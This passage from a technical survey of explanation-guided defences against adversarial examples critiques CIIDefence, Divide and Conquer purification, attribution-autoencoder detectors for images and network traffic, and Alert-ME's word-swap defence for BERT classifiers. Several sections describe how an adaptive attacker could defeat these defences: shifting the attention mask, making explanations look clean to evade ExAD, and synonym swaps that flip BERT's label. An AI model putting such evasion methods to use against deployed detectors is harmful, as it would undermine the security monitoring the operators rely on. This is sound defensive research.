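|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deflection | 96.9% | 69.4% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 85.8% |
| CIIDefence, averaged map | 99.1% | 87.1% | 93.4% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| CIIDefence, one map per label | 99.2% | 87.6% | 93.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

Using a separate map for each label instead of an averaged map adds at most 0.6 points. Even with the averaged map, the defence beats pixel deflection by 12 to 18 points under attack, mainly because of what the supplement calls "global inpainting" and a step that blocks gradients. Comparing the two kinds of map shows that the finer details hardly matter, but it can't show how well the defence would do with areas chosen at random, because an averaged map still highlights influential areas.

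Gupta and Rahtu illustrate six failures. In three, the classifier kept the attacker's label after the image was repaired, which suggests too little cleaning. For example, it still classified a tusker as an "African elephant". In the other three, the classifier chose a new wrong label, which suggests too much cleaning. One attack had changed a paddlewheel's label to "sandbar", and the classifier labelled the repaired image a "trimaran".

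The defence doesn't need to be tuned for each attack. When Gupta and Rahtu tuned its settings on one type of attack and tested it on the others, average accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. In this respect it is more robust than AmI, whose best setting depended on the attack.

CIIDefence's resistance to adaptive attacks is much less certain. Gupta and Rahtu deliberately made its processing non-differentiable and report that it withstood BPDA. But BPDA can greatly overstate a purifier's robustness, as Lee and Kim showed four years later. When they attacked DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, its robust accuracy was 47.18% under BPDA and 0.00% with gradients computed directly through the defence. Some of CIIDefence's steps have no gradient to compute, so an attacker would need a better approximation of them.

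### How Divide and Conquer builds its mask

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, use the same idea with a diffusion model. Instead of DiffPure's uniform noise, they add strong noise where the classifier's attention is highest and weak noise everywhere else.

Their attention map comes from the classifier's own activations. An image classifier processes its input in several blocks of layers (ResNet-50, a common model, has four), and each block ends with a stack of activation grids. For block m, the map at each position is

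G_m = ( Σᵢ |A_mi|^p )^(1/p)

where A_mi is the i-th grid in the stack and p is a whole number. A position scores high if many grids respond strongly there. Pei and colleagues enlarge each block's map to the size of the image, normalise it, and keep the pixels that score above a threshold τ. The mask M contains every pixel that passes in at least one block.

Building the mask takes a single forward pass and no gradients. Like Saliuitl's map, the mask doesn't depend on any particular label, so it isn't strictly an attribution map.

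The normalisation that Pei and colleagues published can't be quite right. They specify a softmax over positions, which would make the pixel scores add up to 1, so at most one pixel per block could pass their preferred threshold of about 0.8. Masks that small could hardly produce the effects they report, so their program probably rescales the maps. Lin and colleagues, who adapted the method for AI agents, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and then mask the top 15% of pixels.

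### Following two pixels through the defence

The denoising has two stages. Take the ImageNet settings, with a noise time of 0.4 inside the mask and 0.2 outside, and two pixels that both have a clean value of 0.40 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1. The attacker raises each to 0.46, which is close to the maximum under a budget of 8/255. Pixel A lies inside the mask and pixel B outside. Under the standard noise schedule, they go through these steps:

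1. At noise time 0.4, the image has a weight of 0.44 and the noise a weight of 0.90. If the random draw for A is 0.5, its value becomes 0.44 × 0.46 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.65. The attacker's 0.06 contributes less than 0.03 of that.
2. Between 0.4 and 0.2, the diffusion model predicts A at each successively lower noise level, using the surrounding pixels as context. The defence discards the model's predictions for B. It goes back to B's attacked value each time and adds fresh noise to match the current level. At 0.3 the weights are 0.63 and 0.78, so a draw of −0.2 gives 0.63 × 0.46 − 0.78 × 0.2 = 0.13.
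3. At 0.2 the defence resets B for the last time. The weights are now 0.81 and 0.58, and a draw of 0.3 gives 0.81 × 0.46 + 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.55.
4. From 0.2 down to 0, the model denoises both pixels in the ordinary way and the mask plays no further part.

The diffusion model was trained on images with uniform noise, so B has to be reset to keep the whole image at one noise level. Resetting also limits how far B can drift from the original. The typical noise on A was about 34 times as large as the remaining perturbation, compared with 12 times for B. The model therefore reconstructs A mostly from its neighbours, while B keeps more of its own value and more of the attack.

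Pei and colleagues' text describes this procedure, but their formula for combining the two parts reverses it:

x(t) = M ⊙ x(t)^known + (1 − M) ⊙ x(t)^unknown

The "known" part is the attacked image with fresh noise, the "unknown" part is the model's prediction, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Since M is 1 where attention is high, the formula would reset A, the influential area, and let the model generate B. A would then get the weaker treatment. The paper's pseudocode has the same reversal.

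The released code supports the text rather than the printed formula. Lin and colleagues wrote a version that returned exactly the same output as the code when given the same input, mask and noise. In their account, the strong noise goes inside the mask, and the area outside it receives fresh noise at each level. The formula is therefore almost certainly a mistake, probably carried over from RePaint, the inpainting method that Pei and colleagues adapted, whose mask marks the pixels to keep.

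Filling a region this way can produce content that matches the surrounding texture but makes no sense as part of the object. RePaint corrects this by adding noise and denoising again about 20 times at every step. Pei and colleagues replace these repetitions with one larger increase in noise and a single denoising step, which needs only one extra call to the network. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, this cut the time from 64 seconds to 7 and the memory from 27.4 to 3.4 gigabytes. The lower time and memory use also make gradient-based tests of the defence more practical.

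Finally, the method purifies the image several times with different noise and averages the classifier's outputs. According to Lin and colleagues, the official version averages 20 runs.

### Why two attacks rank the defences differently

Pei and colleagues tested the method on a fixed random sample of 512 images and report averages over three runs. On CIFAR-10, PGD ran for 200 iterations and AutoAttack for 100, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. As Lee and Kim recommend, they computed the gradients through a shortened version of the purifier. The table gives results for WideResNet-28-10, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, with a budget of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues' adversarially trained model has the highest worst-case figure of the three that Pei and colleagues list for this classifier.

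| Defence | Standard accuracy | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer | 93.16% | 59.38% | 80.45% | 59.38% |
| Adversarial training | 88.54% | 65.93% | 63.38% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Divide and Conquer beats adversarial training by 17 points under AutoAttack but trails it by more than six under PGD. An attacker can choose the stronger attack, so each defence should be judged by its lower figure, which *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes as the usual convention. By that measure, Divide and Conquer is four points less robust than adversarial training, though its accuracy on clean images is 4.6 points higher. Sampling error on 512 images is about four points in either direction, so the two defences may be about equally robust.

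The gap between AutoAttack and PGD results is largest for randomised defences. AutoAttack was slightly stronger than PGD against adversarial training, which gives the same answer every time, but 21 points weaker against Divide and Conquer. Lee and Kim saw the same pattern with DiffPure and with ADP, another purifier, which scored 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD. Reporting only AutoAttack results therefore favours purifiers over adversarial training.

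AutoAttack's version for randomised defences stops after a single wrong answer, a flaw that Liu and colleagues found and that probably explains part of this gap. Their correction tries each candidate 20 times and keeps the one that most often fools the classifier. Nie and colleagues had already noticed that the standard version sometimes attacked DiffPure more effectively than the one meant for randomised defences. Pei and colleagues used the randomised version and don't mention the correction.

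BPDA was weaker still, and left Divide and Conquer with 86.72% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy on the same dataset was therefore about 87%, 80% or 59%, depending on the attack.

The table uses Lee and Kim's PGD result for DiffPure, 46.84%. Pei and colleagues list it as 56.84%, which is probably a typing error. Their AutoAttack figure for DiffPure is the same as Lee and Kim's, and they report a lead of 3.56 points over the next-best purifier. That lead matches a purifier listed at 55.82% in their table, which would not be the next best if DiffPure had scored 56.84%.

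Comparing the worse of the two figures gives a different result for the other norm. The next table compares Divide and Conquer with the best adversarially trained model that Pei and colleagues list in each case. WideResNet-70-16 is a larger classifier of the same type.

| Perturbation | Classifier | Divide and Conquer | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.38% | 63.38% |
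| p = ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 59.79% | 66.56% |
| p = 2, 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.11% | 78.80% |
| p = 2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 87.70% | 82.32% |

Purification therefore does better than adversarial training under one common budget and worse under the other. Pei and colleagues claim to outperform most earlier methods by a wide margin, which is true for purifiers but only partly true for adversarial training.

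### Results on larger images

The strongest evidence for Divide and Conquer comes from ImageNet, where it had 60.06% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained model in the same table. Its standard accuracy was also higher, at 74.51% against 63.86%. The next-best purifier had 56.54% robust accuracy, and DiffPure had 48.24% at its best uniform noise level.

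The attack ran for only 20 iterations, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues found that a longer attack lowered the accuracy of diffusion purification on ImageNet by about 12 points. A similar drop would leave Divide and Conquer at around 48%, still above adversarial training.

The perturbation budget is also in doubt. Pei and colleagues give it as 8/255, but purification papers normally use 4/255 for ImageNet. Their DiffPure results, between 41% and 48%, are close to the 46.92% that Liu and colleagues measured at 4/255, so the smaller budget seems more likely. The ranking is unaffected if all the methods were tested against the same attack, but the 60.06% result isn't reliable evidence of robustness at 8/255.

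No one appears to have repeated the robustness test independently, but Lin and colleagues ran the released code on 256 unattacked ImageNet images. They measured 69.53% accuracy, which is compatible with the published 74.51% given the sample size.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Divide and Conquer had 62.50% robust accuracy, compared with 45.12% for DiffPure at its best noise level and 60.90% for the best adversarially trained model. The purifiers were tested against PGD with EOT and the adversarially trained models against AutoAttack. The comparison is reasonably fair because each type of defence was tested against the attack that usually works better on it, but a lead of 1.6 points over adversarial training is too small to mean much. Divide and Conquer's standard accuracy was 90.04%, below the 95.55% of Lee and Kim's purifier, perhaps because a digit fills so much of its small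 picture that strong noise in the mask can erase the strokes that identify it.

### Whether the position of the mask matters

Pei and colleagues found that raising the threshold, which shrinks the mask, steadily improved standard accuracy. Robust accuracy was highest at a threshold of about 0.8, because smaller masks left more of the attack in place and larger ones damaged the object. On CIFAR-10, the best noise times were 0.2 inside the mask and 0.05 outside it, whereas DiffPure uses 0.1 for the whole image.

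They also removed each of the four blocks from the mask in turn:

| Blocks used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 93.16% | 59.38% |
| Without the first | 92.77% | 58.00% |
| Without the second | 93.16% | 58.00% |
| Without the third | 93.35% | 57.61% |
| Without the fourth | 91.66% | 58.85% |

Pei and colleagues conclude that every block should contribute. The evidence for this is thin, since removing a block lowered robust accuracy by at most 1.77 points, and the full method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.25 points between runs. Removing a block can also only shrink the mask, so any real loss might come from the smaller mask rather than from losing what that block detects.

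Pei and colleagues report no experiment that moves the mask to a different place. The most direct test of whether attention picks the right pixels would be a random mask of the same size. Their comparison with DiffPure shows that the complete method beats uniform noise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the mask's placement. The complete method also averages many runs and adds the resampling step, and even a random mask would mix strong and weak noise.

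Lin and colleagues ran the closest test so far, on shop pages. Removing the mask, so that the whole page received only the weaker noise, reduced the agent's robust accuracy from 87.5% to 84.2% on 60 pages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 273 further pages the difference was 1.6 points, and a statistical test confirmed that the true difference was below five points. With a second model, robust accuracy against the perturbations hardened for the web was 78.3% both with and without the mask. Extending the mask over the whole page was clearly harmful, lowering accuracy on clean pages from 90.0% to 81.5% with no gain in robustness.

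These pages differ from Pei and colleagues' images in ways that could hide a benefit. The perturbations were visible and confined to one product photo, and the attention map came from the agent's vision network. Lin and colleagues did test faint perturbations, at 8/255 over the whole image, on questions about text in photographs. Divide and Conquer raised accuracy on 126 attacked images from 22.8% to 87.6%. This shows that the method can work against faint attacks on a modern model, but they didn't repeat the test without the mask.

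The same study included SSNI, a purifier that estimates how much noise each input needs. SSNI did nearly as well on the faint perturbations, with 84.7%. On the shop pages it achieved only 56.7%, while a fixed noise level that preserved clean accuracy equally well achieved 75.0%. Some of the attacks on the shop pages varied smoothly and so looked like ordinary image content. SSNI's noise estimate for these was barely higher than for clean pages, so it treated them only slightly more strongly.

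Other defences choose where to intervene without using an explanation. Zuo and Zeng (2020), in *Erase and Restore*, erase pixels at random and inpaint them to detect attacks that are small in the L2 norm. They reason that the altered pixels mislead the classifier only in combination, so erasing some of them at random can disrupt the attack. *MANI-PURE* varies the noise by frequency instead of by location because, in its tests, perturbations were concentrated in fine detail. Attention maps may still help, but these results weaken the case that a defence against faint perturbations needs them.

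An explanation signal can also help remove a perturbation without locating it. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) describes a denoiser trained on images that have been attacked to disrupt their class activation features as much as possible. The denoiser learns to bring those features back towards their clean values. It processes the whole image, so it doesn't depend on a mask being in the right place.

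### Whether an attacker could move the mask

Divide and Conquer computes its mask from the attacked image, using the classifier that the attacker is trying to fool. A perturbation can therefore change both the label and the mask. Pei and colleagues may have shifted the mask by accident in their attacks, but they report no attack designed to shift it.

An ordinary gradient attack has little information about how to change the mask, because a pixel either passes the threshold or doesn't. A tiny change in its score usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. An attacker could overcome this with BPDA, or by adding an objective that lowers the activations over the object and raises them over the background. Zhang and colleagues' attacks suggest that this is feasible, since they could place a highlighted shape almost anywhere in an attribution map while still forcing the chosen label. But those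 attacks manipulated a different kind of map, and activations may be harder to rearrange.

DiffPure's results give a rough idea of how far such an attack could lower robust accuracy on ImageNet. The object would receive uniform noise at 0.2 if the mask moved entirely onto the background, and at 0.4 if the mask spread over the whole image. DiffPure's robust accuracy was about 41% at both levels. An attacker who controlled the mask might therefore cancel most of the method's advantage over DiffPure and bring its robust accuracy close to the 39.11% of adversarial training. Averaging over many runs might keep the accuracy somewhat higher.

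The adaptive attack by Lin and colleagues doesn't establish whether the mask improves robustness. It passed exact gradients through every denoising step but didn't approximate the mask's threshold. Under this attack, Divide and Conquer had 57.5% robust accuracy with four denoising steps, compared with 50.8% for uniform noise at 0.2 with two steps. The small difference may be due to the mask, the extra steps or chance.

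### Correcting images without a generative model

In *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, Kao, Chen and colleagues use an explanation of the wrong label to decide which pixels to change, without a generative model. They assume that a perfect detector has already identified the attacked images. The attacker they consider knows the classifier but ignores the defence.

One version uses Grad-CAM, or a variant based on integrated gradients, to find the area that supports the wrong label. It randomly deletes some of the pixels there or replaces them with pixels from a blurred copy, and repeats this several times to settle on a label. The other version uses iGOS, an explanation method that searches for the mask that most reduces the score of a given label. The corrected image is

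φ = I_a ⊙ M + I_g ⊙ (1 − M)

where I_a is the attacked image and I_g its blurred copy. Each value of M lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means more blur. Kao and colleagues dropped the terms that normally keep an iGOS mask small and smooth, because they wanted it to select individual pixels. They also stop the search once the wrong label's probability has fallen far enough, since a longer search destroys the object.

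The experiments include random deletion over the whole image, which helps check whether the explanation selects better pixels than chance. The table gives the share of PGD attacks (p = ∞) that each method corrected. The ImageNet test used 15 classes.

| Correction | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion, whole image | 26% | 22% | 23% |
| Deletion guided by Grad-CAM | 33% | 22% | 25% |
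| Blur, whole image | 43% | 27% | 29% |
| Blur guided by Grad-CAM | 31% | 35% | 43% |
| Autoencoder | 55% | 62% | 71% |
| iGOS | 90% | 78% | 57% |
| iGOS after JPEG compression | 91% | 78% | 93% |

Deleting pixels where Grad-CAM is high was hardly better than deleting pixels at random on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet classes. When pixels were blurred instead, Grad-CAM guidance helped on those two datasets but hurt on MNIST. The autoencoder, which uses no explanation, outperformed every Grad-CAM version in these tests. Kao and colleagues found that the best Grad-CAM settings varied from image to image, and no range suited most images.

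iGOS did much better, and on the two sets of small images it easily beat the autoencoder. It has a built-in advantage, however, because it searches directly for changes that lower the score of the current label, which the perfect detector has already declared wrong. On a clean image, the same search would push the classifier away from the correct answer. The method therefore depends on the detector, and explanation-based detectors are often unreliable against an attacker who plans for them.

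Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, use Grad-CAM to find influential regions to preserve, whereas CIIDefence replaces such regions first. One of their methods masks all but the high-activation regions while refining the classifier, so that the classifier learns to ignore irrelevant features. This method improved accuracy under FGSM, and a version that blurs the masked regions gave the largest gains under PGD.

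## Learning what normal explanations look like

Kao and colleagues' corrections work only on images a detector has already flagged. One way to build such a detector is to train a generative or reconstructive model on explanations instead of on inputs, as hybrid defences usually do. A model trained on the explanations of clean inputs reconstructs similar explanations well, so the defence flags an input when the model reconstructs its explanation poorly.

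This design doesn't repair anything, so of the first three premises it depends only on premise 2, that an attack leaves a trace in the explanation. It doesn't need the clean version of an attacked input, as measures of drift do, or attacked inputs to learn from, as the SHAP detector of Fidel and colleagues does.

### From attribution scores to an alarm

The method has four steps:

1. Run the explanation method on every clean training input xᵢ. The result is an attribution vector zᵢ, with one score per feature.
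2. Train an autoencoder A on these vectors to minimise the average squared reconstruction error, (1/K) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − A(zᵢ)‖₂², where K is the number of vectors.
3. Compute the error for clean inputs held back from training, and set a threshold τ at a high percentile of these errors, such as the 95th or 99th.
4. For each new input, compute the attribution vector z and the error s = ‖z − A(z)‖₂². Raise an alarm if s is greater than τ.

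The percentile sets the false positive rate in advance. With the 99th percentile, about 1% of clean inputs will raise an alarm, provided that future inputs resemble the held-out ones.

The network monitor from the earlier SHAP example gives the average record a 10% probability of being an attack. Suppose it also uses packet size as a third feature. In clean data, the SHAP value of the connection count is usually about twice that of the login rate, and the value for packet size is close to zero. An autoencoder that compresses the three values into a single number k can learn to rebuild them as (2k, k, 0). For SHAP values (z₁, z₂, z₃), the closest fit is k = (2z₁ + z₂)/5.

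| Record | SHAP values | Rebuilt values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised intrusion | (0.45, 0.25, 0.00) | (0.46, 0.23, 0.00) | 0.0005 |
| Disguised intrusion | (0.30, 0.15, −0.50) | (0.30, 0.15, 0.00) | 0.25 |

The first record's values add up to 0.70, so the monitor's output is 80%. In the second, the attacker has changed the packet size enough to outweigh the other evidence. The values add up to −0.05, the output is 5%, and the monitor labels the intrusion normal. But the autoencoder can't rebuild a large negative score for packet size, so its error exceeds the threshold of 0.02 and the detector raises an alarm.

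An attack that produced the values (−0.04, −0.02, 0.00) would have no reconstruction error, so it would go undetected. A benign record with an unusual packet size might trigger a false alarm.

### One reconstructor for each class

Three groups published versions of this idea in 2021. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, used the plain gradient as the explanation and trained a separate autoencoder for each of the ten MNIST digits. If the classifier labels an image "7", the detector passes the image's gradient map to the autoencoder for sevens. Each autoencoder compresses a map's 784 scores into 64 numbers.

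They tested it against FGSM, PGD and MIM (a variant of FGSM that builds up momentum over repeated steps), and kept only the attacks that changed the label. The table gives the AUC averaged over the digits, with attack budgets in the p = ∞ norm.

| Budget | FGSM | PGD | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 0.958 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 0.3 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Ko and Lim compared their detection accuracy with published results for four earlier detectors, which they did not rerun. The best of these was more accurate against FGSM at every budget (95.1% versus 92.3% at 0.1). Ko and Lim's detector was more accurate against PGD, but by less than 0.1 percentage points at the two larger budgets. They do not report a false positive rate. Their attacker knew the classifier's parameters and the training data, but the attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

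In *ExAD*, Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) used five explanation methods and trained one autoencoder for each combination of class and method, or 50 for a ten-class dataset. ExAD treats an image as attacked if any of the five autoencoders for its label flags the explanation as abnormal. This rule could easily produce many false alarms, so they set each autoencoder's threshold to flag at most 0.2% of clean validation images.

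MagNet is a useful comparison because its autoencoders learn from the images themselves. Vardhan and colleagues tested both defences against six attacks, including three versions of C&W. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | False positives, ExAD | False positives, MagNet | Lowest detection rate, ExAD | Lowest detection rate, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.62% | 0.50% | 100% | 84% |
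| Fashion-MNIST | 0.85% | 0.81% | 100% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82% | 4.25% | 99% | 76% |

MagNet was weakest against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, while ExAD caught nearly everything. Some of the difference may come from combining 50 small autoencoders rather than from using explanations. Each attack was also tested on only 100 examples, so a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 97%. Two of the six attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.3 even on CIFAR-10, nearly ten times the usual 8/255.

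Vardhan and colleagues also considered the plain gradient but rejected it because its results on their validation images were "unacceptable". Ko and Lim's good results with the same explanation may reflect their more lenient measure, AUC, which averages over all possible thresholds, while ExAD needs each detector to work at a false positive rate of 0.2%.

Only Vardhan and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They used a second version of ExAD, which replaces the autoencoders with networks trained on explanations of both clean and attacked images. The attacker adjusted a successful adversarial example until one explanation method produced a map like that of a clean image. The detector for that method then usually failed, but the detectors for the other methods often caught the attack. Overall detection averaged between 88.6% and 99.7%, depending on the method the attacker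 targeted, and the lowest result on any dataset was 80.7%, on CIFAR-10.

These results give some support to Zhang and colleagues' untested proposal to run several explanation methods side by side, although similar methods tended to fail together. Vardhan and colleagues also tried to fool all five methods at once. They failed partly because the attack ran out of memory and partly because each method needed different settings, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed. No one has shown how the autoencoder version would do in either test.

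### Attacks missing from the training data

The main reason to train a detector only on clean explanations is that it should then work against attacks nobody anticipated. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, tested this on a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They trained a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a range of possible codes instead of a single one, on the SHAP values of genuine X-rays. For comparison, they trained a supervised network on the SHAP values of both genuine and attacked X-rays. The table gives detection accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

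| Attack used in training → attack used in test | Supervised network | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| PGD → PGD | 100% | 88% |
| C&W → C&W | 100% | 85% |
| PGD → C&W | 55% | 86% |
| C&W → PGD | 65% | 88% |

The supervised network had perfect accuracy on the attack it was trained on but did little better than guessing on the other. The autoencoder's accuracy hardly changed between the two attacks. Watson and Al Moubayed did use attacked examples to decide how large an error should count as suspicious, but a cut-off set using one attack also worked on the other.

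The same method largely failed on health records. The variational autoencoder's accuracy was 66% on intensive-care records and 53% on records of routine examinations, while a supervised network scored 77% and 81%. The attack on these records, LAVA, uses the classifier's saliency scores to choose a few changes that a doctor would be unlikely to notice. Watson and Al Moubayed believe LAVA therefore disturbs the SHAP values less.

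Strong attacks seem to be the easiest to detect this way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that uses no autoencoder and instead measures how far an input's attributions lie from their nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUC of 0.982 against PGD and 0.972 against AutoAttack, but only 0.880 against the single-step FGSM. Ko and Lim's results follow the same pattern. This is probably because a strong attack pushes the classifier well past the point where the label changes, which distorts the explanation more than necessary. An attacker trying to avoid detection could stop earlier.

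### Fingerprints of network traffic

The most impressive figures come from intrusion detection. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) used CIC-IoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 real devices in a testbed. Their classifier uses 39 features to label records as benign or malicious, and an autoencoder learns the SHAP values of clean records, which they call attribution fingerprints. They set the threshold at 0.02, the 99th percentile of the autoencoder's errors on clean validation records.

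The baseline was an autoencoder of the same design without SHAP. The paper says in one place that this baseline was trained on FGSM examples and in another that it was trained only on clean data. Each row of the table shows the number of mistakes out of 10,000 records.

| Mistakes | SHAP autoencoder | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM attacks missed | 52 | 1,023 |
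| PGD attacks missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool attacks missed | 96 | 3,351 |

The SHAP autoencoder detected between 99.0% and 100% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.45%. DeepFool's minimal perturbations were the hardest to detect. The SHAP values suggest how the detector works. The time between packets ranked 33rd of the 39 features in clean records, but second under FGSM and fourth under PGD. An autoencoder trained only on tiny scores for that feature will rebuild a large one badly, as happened with packet size in the worked example.

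Sharma and colleagues' AUC was at least 0.998 for every attack, while Maseno and colleagues never got above 0.88 with SHAP values from network traffic. Part of the gap arises because Maseno and colleagues counted a perturbed record as normal if its label had not changed, whereas Sharma and colleagues compared perturbed records with untouched ones. Sharma and colleagues' test is closer to practice, but also easier.

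The study's results may look better than they would on a real network. According to the published formula, the fingerprints come only from malicious records. If the 10,000 clean test records also came only from malicious records, the false positive rate of 0.45% doesn't apply to benign traffic, which makes up most of what a network carries.

The attacks may also have produced impossible records. FGSM and PGD can change any feature by a fractional amount within their budget, including yes-or-no features such as whether a record uses Telnet, and Sharma and colleagues do not describe any step to keep the records valid. Under PGD, Telnet rose from 37th to tenth in importance. A record with a fractional Telnet value would be easy to detect, but no attacker could send one.

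El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how often attacks still succeed when the records must obey such rules. After they corrected the rule violations, the success rate of FGSM at a budget of 0.1 fell from 63.7% to 51.5%, and that of PGD from 74.6% to 58.8%. More than half of the attacks still worked, so detectors should also be tested against attacks that obey the rules.

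Sharma and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier, but they didn't test any attack on the detector. Watson and Al Moubayed also left such an attack to future work.

### When attacks are rare

All these tests used large numbers of attacked inputs, while a real system may see very few. Let d be the detection rate, f the false positive rate and r the share of inputs that are attacks. The probability that an alarm is real is

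P(attack | alarm) = d·r / ( d·r + f·(1 − r) )

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks. The detector catches 95 of them but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. An analyst who spent one minute on each alarm would need 21 eight-hour shifts.

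With Sharma and colleagues' figures for FGSM, this would improve only to about one real alarm in 46. For half of all alarms to be real at 95% detection, the false positive rate would have to be below one in 10,000. At that rate, a test on 10,000 clean records would produce only about one false alarm, which is too few to establish the rate.

The operator can raise the threshold, but setting it reliably at the 99.99th percentile requires far more clean data, and the higher threshold lets more attacks through. The operator also has to decide what to do with flagged inputs. Blocking every flagged record would block about a hundred legitimate ones for each attack.

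### The cost of explaining every input

A classifier needs one pass through the network to label a record, but the detector also needs an explanation of each label. Exact SHAP values for a neural network are out of reach unless the input is very small. For feature j in a set F of M features, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ_(S ⊆ F∖{j}) [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

where f(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. The sum runs over every subset of the other features. With 39 features there are 2³⁸ of these, about 275 billion, so in practice SHAP values for neural networks are approximations.

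El-Mahmoud and colleagues timed several explanation methods, adapted to follow protocol rules, on intrusion detectors. They don't describe the hardware, so the ratios are more informative than the times. The last column is calculated for one machine explaining a million records in sequence.

| Method | Time per explanation | Time for a million records |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 6.7 ms | 1.9 hours |
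| Integrated gradients | 54.6 ms | 15 hours |
| SHAP | 248.5 to 1,990.7 ms | 3 to 23 days |
| LIME | 1,690.6 to 1,738.0 ms | 20 days |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, without repeated sampling. Sharma and colleagues used a form of SHAP that builds on DeepLIFT, so their detector may be faster than the SHAP row suggests. They call the method fast and suitable for devices with limited resources, but give no timings. ExAD must compute five explanations per input.

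Using SHAP only while designing the system takes less computation. Roshan and Zafar (2021), in *Utilizing XAI Technique to Improve Autoencoder Based Model*, trained an autoencoder on the traffic itself and used SHAP to find the 30 features that contributed most to its errors on known intrusions. They then retrained it on those features alone, and the finished detector had an AUC of 0.969 without computing any explanations when running. But they tested it on ordinary denial-of-service traffic and not on adversarial examples, so the study doesn't show whether this design would catch them.

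### Honest inputs and changing traffic

A large reconstruction error means only that an explanation is unusual, and unaltered inputs can also have unusual explanations. In Watson and Al Moubayed's X-ray test, images showing an enlarged heart made up 29% of the data but 40% of the detector's mistakes. An X-ray with the condition was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be misjudged as one without it. This would be a particular problem in a hospital, because ill patients would be more likely to have their scans delayed.

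Vardhan and colleagues measured ExAD's low false positive rates only on correctly classified images, which also leaves out the roughly 15% of clean CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier gets wrong. An alarm on one of these images may be useful, but it still leads someone to investigate an attack that didn't happen. They also found that adding random noise to clean images made their explanations noisier and led to more false alarms. A cheap camera or a poor connection could have a similar effect.

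What counts as normal network traffic also changes as people install new devices and update old ones. If a new type of device came to account for 2% of clean traffic and all its explanations exceeded the threshold, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 3%. Sharma and colleagues trained and tested on different records from the same testbed, so their results don't show how quickly performance would decline as traffic changed. They list continual learning, in which the detector keeps updating itself, as future work.

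Changes to the system can have the same effect as changes in the traffic. Retraining the classifier alters its explanations, so the operator has to recompute the attributions, retrain the autoencoder and set a new threshold. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that attributions depend on the reference records and altered copies that the explanation method uses, so changing the method's settings may also be enough to require this. Frequent updates would keep the detector current, but if they draw on recent traffic without careful checks, an attacker could gradually introduce unusual records until the autoencoder learned to rebuild their explanations too.

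## Finding and rewriting altered words in text

Readers can see every change to a text, so attackers usually swap a few words for others with nearly the same meaning, or misspell them slightly. *Alert-ME* (Sabir, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a restaurant review, "The Fish N Chips are excellent". BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt into a text classifier, labels the review positive. If an attacker changes "excellent" to "first-class", BERT labels it negative, though a person would read both versions the same way.

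Alert-ME is a defence against such swaps. It would treat the altered review roughly as follows, with hypothetical numbers:

1. It measures how much each word contributed to the label "negative". Nearly all the weight falls on "first-class", a more lopsided pattern than in most clean reviews, so a detector flags the text.
2. It hides each word in turn. Without "first-class", the classifier's confidence in "negative" drops from 80% to 30%, while the other words make little difference. "First-class" is also rare in the training data, so Alert-ME marks it as suspect.
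3. It tries replacements such as "excellent", "great" and "premium". "Excellent" lowers the confidence in "negative" to 5%, keeps the meaning and is a common word, so it gets the highest score.
4. It runs the detector and the classifier again. The detector no longer flags the review and the label has changed to "positive", so Alert-ME returns that label.

### How Alert-ME works

Sabir and colleagues first posted the method in 2023 under the name IT-DT, and their October 2025 revision calls it EDIT. It protects transformers, the type of network to which BERT belongs. In each layer of a transformer, several attention heads assign weights that determine how much each word draws on every other word. Alert-ME builds its attribution map A by going through the layers and adding

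A ← A + mean over heads of max(0, W ⊙ ∇W)

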